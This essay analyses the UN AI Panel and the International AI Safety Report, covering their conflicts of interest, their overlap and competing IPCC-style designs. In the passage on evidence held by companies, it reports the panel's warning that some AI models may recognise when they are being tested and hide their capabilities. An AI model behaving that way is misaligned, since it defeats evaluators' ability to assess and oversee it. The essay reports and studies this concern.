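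Other critics doubt that the panel can be neutral. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design the systems, and that this is a political choice that looks like a technical one. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act", although the report later attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same subjects. But both agencies answer to governments, so they can't easily do what an independent panel does.

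### Company jobs and donors' money

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one of them as Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind. The four can't outvote the other 36 members, but they may have extra influence in discussions of how the newest models work, because they know things that academics don't. That knowledge is also the best reason to include them, as it was for the engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel.

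The European Union's delegate asked in June how the panel manages such conflicts. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality rules and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. Every member has also promised, as a UN expert, not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether the panel applies them. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database.

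The panel's funding raises a similar problem. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" while the UN was short of cash. According to a United Nations transcript, when a reporter asked António Guterres how an organisation with no money would do that, he said he was sure of finding funds for a purpose of global interest. In June, Bengio was still asking governments to pay for more in-person meetings. By July the donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report names them but gives no amounts or conditions.

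On 25 September Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper Byline Times raised them. Such ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and four days earlier the panel had published a brief that was unflattering to OpenAI. But a conflict uncovered by a journalist harms a panel's credibility far more than one the panel has already disclosed. In July, Tucker and colleagues had asked for fuller disclosure.

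People in this field without a tie of some kind are hard to find. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå researchers' article, disclosed beneath the article that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network. Tucker and colleagues accept that disclosure isn't enough. They recommend a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for when members must step aside, and a pooled fund so that no donor's money supports a particular piece of work.

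The UN also has interests in the result. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the preliminary report, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies. The editing staff answer to the panel on content, which is a good safeguard. But the panel describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. Its members may well have reached that view on their own, but a sceptical government will notice that the panel has a UN secretariat.

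### Two bodies with one chair

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. He is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. The table shows how the two bodies differ.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 30, under Bengio | 40 members, under Bengio and Ressa |
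| Subject | Risks from the most advanced systems | Benefits, risks and impacts outside the military |
| What governments can do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint members and question the co-chairs |
| Outside review | Specialists, advisers, companies and civil society | None described for the first report |
| Companies' part | 18 reviewed the draft | Four members work for big American firms |
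| Staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN agencies |

Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir connect the two assessments. They sit on the UN AI Panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN also nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel. Both reports warn policymakers of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The UN AI Panel took that idea from the Safety Report, which it cites.

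So when the two reports agree, readers shouldn't count that as two separate judgements. As with rival climate assessments, a second report does little to correct errors it shares with the first. Nobody can measure how much these two have in common, but their shared leader, advisers and framework suggest that they aren't fully independent.

The overlap has advantages. Few people know the subject well enough to lead such an assessment, and a shared chair helps the two bodies avoid duplicating work. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly so that their report would complement the UN's. But dividing the field leaves fewer questions on which one body could catch the other's mistakes.

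Both assessments also depend too much on Bengio's reputation and opinions. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that he was the only speaker from outside industry and government when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, and that the Council could have invited Ressa as well. This is not a criticism of Bengio's work, and his views on the danger may be right. But if they are wrong, both assessments could be biased in the same direction, and governments would have no third one of similar standing to compare them with. Appointing a different chair for the Safety Report would be an easy way to make agreement between the two more informative.

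## Whether AI needs a panel on the climate model

People were already calling for "an IPCC for AI" before governments met at Bletchley in 2023, but they disagree on what to copy. Some want governments to help produce the report, as they do at the IPCC. Others want a report that has the IPCC's reputation but is produced without governments.

### Three plans and an objection

The best-known plan came partly from the AI industry. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) about two weeks before the summit. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and then ran another AI company, Inflection, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the design a week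 later. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

Suleyman and Schmidt thought lawmakers were about to regulate AI without understanding it. The panel the two proposed would tell lawmakers which models existed, what those models could do and how they might develop over the next three years. It would leave policy to others and do no research of its own.

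They wanted researchers to run the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Although they modelled it on the IPCC, whose plenary consists of government delegates, IPAIS would have been an independent panel, closer to the International AI Safety Report that followed. One of their design principles was respect for corporate intellectual property. A panel probably does need such a rule if companies are to show it anything, but two of the seven people who proposed this one had a stake in it, because they ran companies that IPAIS would have assessed.

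*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommends two reports because, it argues, no single body can be fast, rigorous and open to every country. Including more governments slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information from companies. The paper followed a July 2024 workshop held by Carnegie and an Oxford research group, and its 24 authors don't all endorse every point.

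Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments as deeply involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate report on the most advanced systems at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientist-led report under the UN because they thought it might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win over governments. A year later, the General Assembly set up roughly what they had advised against. The UN AI Panel's first brief was about losing control of AI, so the fear of dilution seems mistaken so far. It is still unclear whether the panel will win governments over.

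Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to get both benefits from one body in their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wrote it at Oxford while diplomats were negotiating the UN panel's terms, and Trager had also worked on the Carnegie paper. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft a yearly report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would then consider it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds vote, or 27 states.

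This would end the single-country veto, but it would also let 27 governments overrule the scientists, who have their own veto at the IPCC. The council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the report as a whole, so 14 states voting together could apparently hold it up. One good safeguard against this is that four expert working groups would publish their own reports every six months without a council vote.

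The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any AI panel modelled on the IPCC. In the institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written just after the Bletchley summit, James Broughel argues that the IPCC exaggerates risk, pushes scientists to conform and lets governments fill author teams with allies. Broughel also fears that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies may sell them. A colleague, Jessica Melugin, argues in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that global regulation sacrifices too many benefits by overrating risks and underrating human ingenuity. In *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, which Fox News also carried, Melugin objects that letting governments shape the final reports politicises the science.

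The complaints about governments have some merit, but IPAIS would have had hardly any government involvement. The charge of exaggeration is weaker, given the IPCC's record on sea level and Arctic ice. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accused the IPCC of understating how fast the climate would change. IPAIS would not have had the power to approve models, because Suleyman and colleagues ruled out regulatory powers for it. Neither of the two existing AI assessments can stop a product from going on sale.

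The table compares the three plans, with the two Carnegie reports in separate rows.

| Plan | Writers | What governments could do to the text | Pace | Evidence from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPAIS | Researchers | Nothing | "Regularly" | Companies share it voluntarily |
| Carnegie, UN report | Scientists working with governments | Help shape it, on the IPCC's model | Every few years | Partly through the other report |
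| Carnegie, report on advanced AI | Independent academics | Nothing | At least yearly | Through trusted intermediaries |
| Oxford | Expert committee and four working groups | Amend it by two thirds, or add a footnote | Yearly, with reports from the groups every six months | Industry council, and up to three experts with industry ties in each group |

### How fast the subject moves

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI. In January 2025 the best model solved 19% of them. By May 2026 the best score was 88%, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If a panel had started an assessment in January 2025 and taken as long as the IPCC did over its sixth, its last main report would come out in July 2031. Its chapter on mathematics would have been badly out of date before the second draft was complete.

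One test can exaggerate progress, because models sometimes memorise published answers and solving set problems isn't the same as doing useful work. But scores on other tests rose too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

A defender of the climate model could answer that government approval isn't why the IPCC is slow. Its first three reports took only 21 months, including approval. IPBES also has government approval, and Oweke puts its cycle at three years. Most of the time goes into reading an enormous literature and drafting and reviewing the report, and a smaller AI report would need much less of all three. The Oxford plan fits a vote by governments into a single year.

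This answer has merit, but 21 months is still longer than FrontierMath scores took to rise from 19% to 88%. It also assumes that governments won't deadlock over the publication date, as the IPCC's members have. Setting up the body also takes time. The UN AI Panel's members started work 17 months after leaders agreed to create it, even though governments weren't asking for control of its text.

Other parts of the subject change more slowly. Developers build and test AI mainly for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages, and a careful three-year study of how that affects schools and clinics would still be useful when it came out. These different speeds support Carnegie's division of labour, with a yearly expert report on the most advanced systems and a slower one on the rest. A full IPCC-style plenary could not keep up with the most advanced systems, but the Oxford plan probably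 could, as long as the working groups published on time and the council didn't delay the yearly report.

### Evidence that companies hold

Climate assessors work mostly from public data and published research. Private companies produced 91% of notable new AI models in 2025, according to the UN AI Panel, and they decide most of what outsiders learn about those models. The panel found that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

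Much of the expertise has moved to companies as well. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that 42% of people with AI doctorates stayed in academia in 2011, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did and more than 70% went into industry. Company researchers can't always publish freely. Oweke notes that some big American technology firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

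The best argument for bringing governments in may be that they can pass laws requiring companies to disclose information, which professors can't do. The European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A government's AI safety institute can also ask to test a model, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulators has a reason to agree.

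There is a precedent in radiation. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955, relies on data from governments. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit it with shaping safety standards around the world for nearly seventy years. But as Pouget and colleagues point out, governments only supply the committee with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts. They don't approve the text. (Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because radiation science is much more stable and the committee stays out of economics.)

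Governments can help an assessment get evidence without controlling its wording. A right to approve sentences, however, gives a delegate no access to a company's files. Most governments in a world plenary would also have no legal authority over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The few with that authority might keep what they learned secret, since test results on a dangerous model can matter for national security.

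IPAIS would have relied on companies to share information because they trusted the panel to protect it. Where they refused, the panel would have collected whatever was public. Companies could have stopped sharing at any time, which would have given the panel a reason not to upset them. The Oxford plan would put people from the companies on an advisory council and in the working groups, where they could spot mistakes and explain new developments but wouldn't have to share any information.

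Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as safety institutes, collect sensitive data, then combine and anonymise it before publication. They also mention proposals for reporting requirements and for rules protecting companies that report honestly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly recommends a neutral centre for sharing risk information, although industry would lead the sharing.

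An assessment panel would need results from independent tests as well as better access to documents. The UN AI Panel warns that some models may recognise when someone is testing them and could hide what they can do. One way to check whether a model is hiding something is to examine its internal activity, which outsiders can do with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access. Such testing is research, which the IPCC does not do and none of these plans include, so a panel will have to rely on independent testers for this evidence, whatever role governments have in the panel.

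Companies' control of the evidence is therefore a reason to prefer Carnegie's intermediaries, ideally backed by laws in the countries where the big developers are based. It adds little to the case for a plenary. It also weakens the Competitive Enterprise Institute's position, because without any panel the public would depend even more on what companies choose to reveal.

### What a consensus text would hide

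Climate scientists largely agreed about future warming before the IPCC existed, but AI experts have no similar agreement about catastrophic risk. The article on the OECD's site notes that experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, and that the field has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. Velasco and colleagues go further, saying that scientists have no consensus yet on what AI is or what effects it can have.

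AI researchers also have less practice in reaching agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that until recently little depended on whether they agreed. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, itself organise the effort to reach consensus, using some of the IPCC's methods.

A panel can always find a sentence that everyone will sign, but the sentence may not help much. Suppose half of a panel's 40 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other half put it at 20%. All 40 could agree that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a phrase the UN AI Panel uses about the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks. A minister would want to respond very differently to 0.1% and 20%, but couldn't tell from that sentence that either figure had any support. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help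 either, because it gives about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes.

Maria Ressa's remarks at the report's launch have the same limitation. According to The National, she said that no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will do what people tell them to. That is true and worth saying, but both halves of the imaginary panel could accept it, because it doesn't address how likely the danger is, which is the main thing the experts disagree about.

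Government negotiators would probably make this worse. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* expected a climate-style panel to come under commercial and geopolitical pressure to play down risks. Some governments might also push for more about benefits. When the interim Safety Report came out in 2024, the Irish representative on its advisory panel wrote a short dissent calling the tone "excessively negative". This was a good way to handle the disagreement, because Ireland put its objection on record and the authors didn't have to soften the text to satisfy it.

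But the climate panel didn't start with agreement on everything either. The IPCC concluded only in 1995, seven years after governments founded it, that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. AI experts might also converge as evidence comes in, and a regular assessment could show them which studies would settle their disputes. Agreeing on what nobody knows can be useful too, as the article on the OECD's site suggests, because governments then know they will have to decide without proof.

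This is a good reason to have a panel now, but not to make it wait for consensus before it mentions a possibility. Warren Pearce and Martin Mahony, two British social scientists, warn that the IPCC's model doesn't transfer easily to other subjects. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, they also reject the idea that politicians can only use unanimous advice, since dealing with conflicting opinions is most of what politicians do.

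The Oxford plan has the best rule on this point. Its expert committee and working groups would include every credible position on an issue, which would also address much of Broughel's complaint about conformity. Somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible. The plan's voting procedure undermines the rule, because 27 governments could vote to delete a position the experts had included, but a panel could adopt the rule without that procedure.

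On some AI questions, a panel can already present conflicting evidence side by side. The UN AI Panel's report cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. Readers can then ask what differs between the two countries. There are no such data on catastrophe, so the panel would have to publish its members' own estimates and the reasons for them.

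### Whose acceptance matters

No small group of countries could stop climate change, so it made sense to get nearly every government to accept the same findings. Far fewer countries develop advanced AI. The UN AI Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Organisations in those two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. If a report persuaded every government except these two, most of the laboratories it covered could carry on as before.

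Hughes advises that a new panel should involve both the people who hold the relevant knowledge and the people who will have to act on the findings. For climate, those are mostly scientists and governments, but for advanced AI, a handful of companies hold much of the knowledge and would have to do much of the acting. Taken literally, this advice would give those companies a seat at the approval session, where they could argue over sentences about their own products. They should answer questions and comment on drafts, but the ownership argument is rather alarming when applied to the firms under assessment.

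Without the United States, such a panel would lose less expertise than one might think, since American scientists could still take part, as they do on the UN AI Panel. It would lose more evidence, because the US government has the most direct legal power over most of the leading developers. The greatest loss would be in the ability to act. According to Tucker and colleagues, a directive from the US Department of Commerce in June 2026 forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. They stayed off for 18 days. Probably no other government could have done that to an American company, and the United States did it without a treaty or an international panel.

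The offer of a veto clearly isn't enough by itself to bring the United States into a climate-style AI panel, because it had a veto over IPCC summaries and left anyway. If it did join an AI panel with the same rules, it could block sentences about American companies, much as oil exporters resist sentences about fossil fuels. Under the Oxford plan it couldn't, because it would have one vote in 40. Morse and colleagues want the council to always include the leading AI countries, but a government with three quarters of the computing power has little reason to join a council that can outvote it.

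The expert report that Carnegie proposed doesn't need any government's consent, so it could carry on without the United States. Finding an institution to host it is harder. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. The safety institutes were close to the AI companies but came from a small group of mostly rich countries. The OECD has long published yearly technical reports, but China isn't a member. The science council is more independent of governments, but its funding is less secure. None of the three could both bring the United States and China together on equal terms and be sure of its funding.

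Advocates of a UN-wide process can reply that the rest of the world has some power. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC each control at least 80% of a step in making advanced chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market. Countries with no AI industry still have to deal with job losses, fraud and unsafe products. Yet 118 of them, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI, and many of these can join such discussions only through the UN.

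This is a strong case for including these countries, though a plenary would serve some of them badly. Taiwan, home of the most important chip manufacturer, would have no seat because it isn't a member of the UN. A small country with no AI specialists in its civil service would gain little from a week of arguing over sentences about model evaluations. It would gain more if it could nominate experts, put questions to the authors and ask for a report on something it needs, such as AI tools for local health workers.

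The balance of power is therefore a reason to write separate reports for Carnegie's two audiences, but not for the UN to copy the IPCC, as Carnegie suggests. A broad UN report can serve most governments without their approving it, and a specialist report can try to persuade the two governments and the few companies that decide what happens in frontier AI. The specialist report would have to rely on its quality to persuade them. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN used it even though it had no formal link to the UN process.
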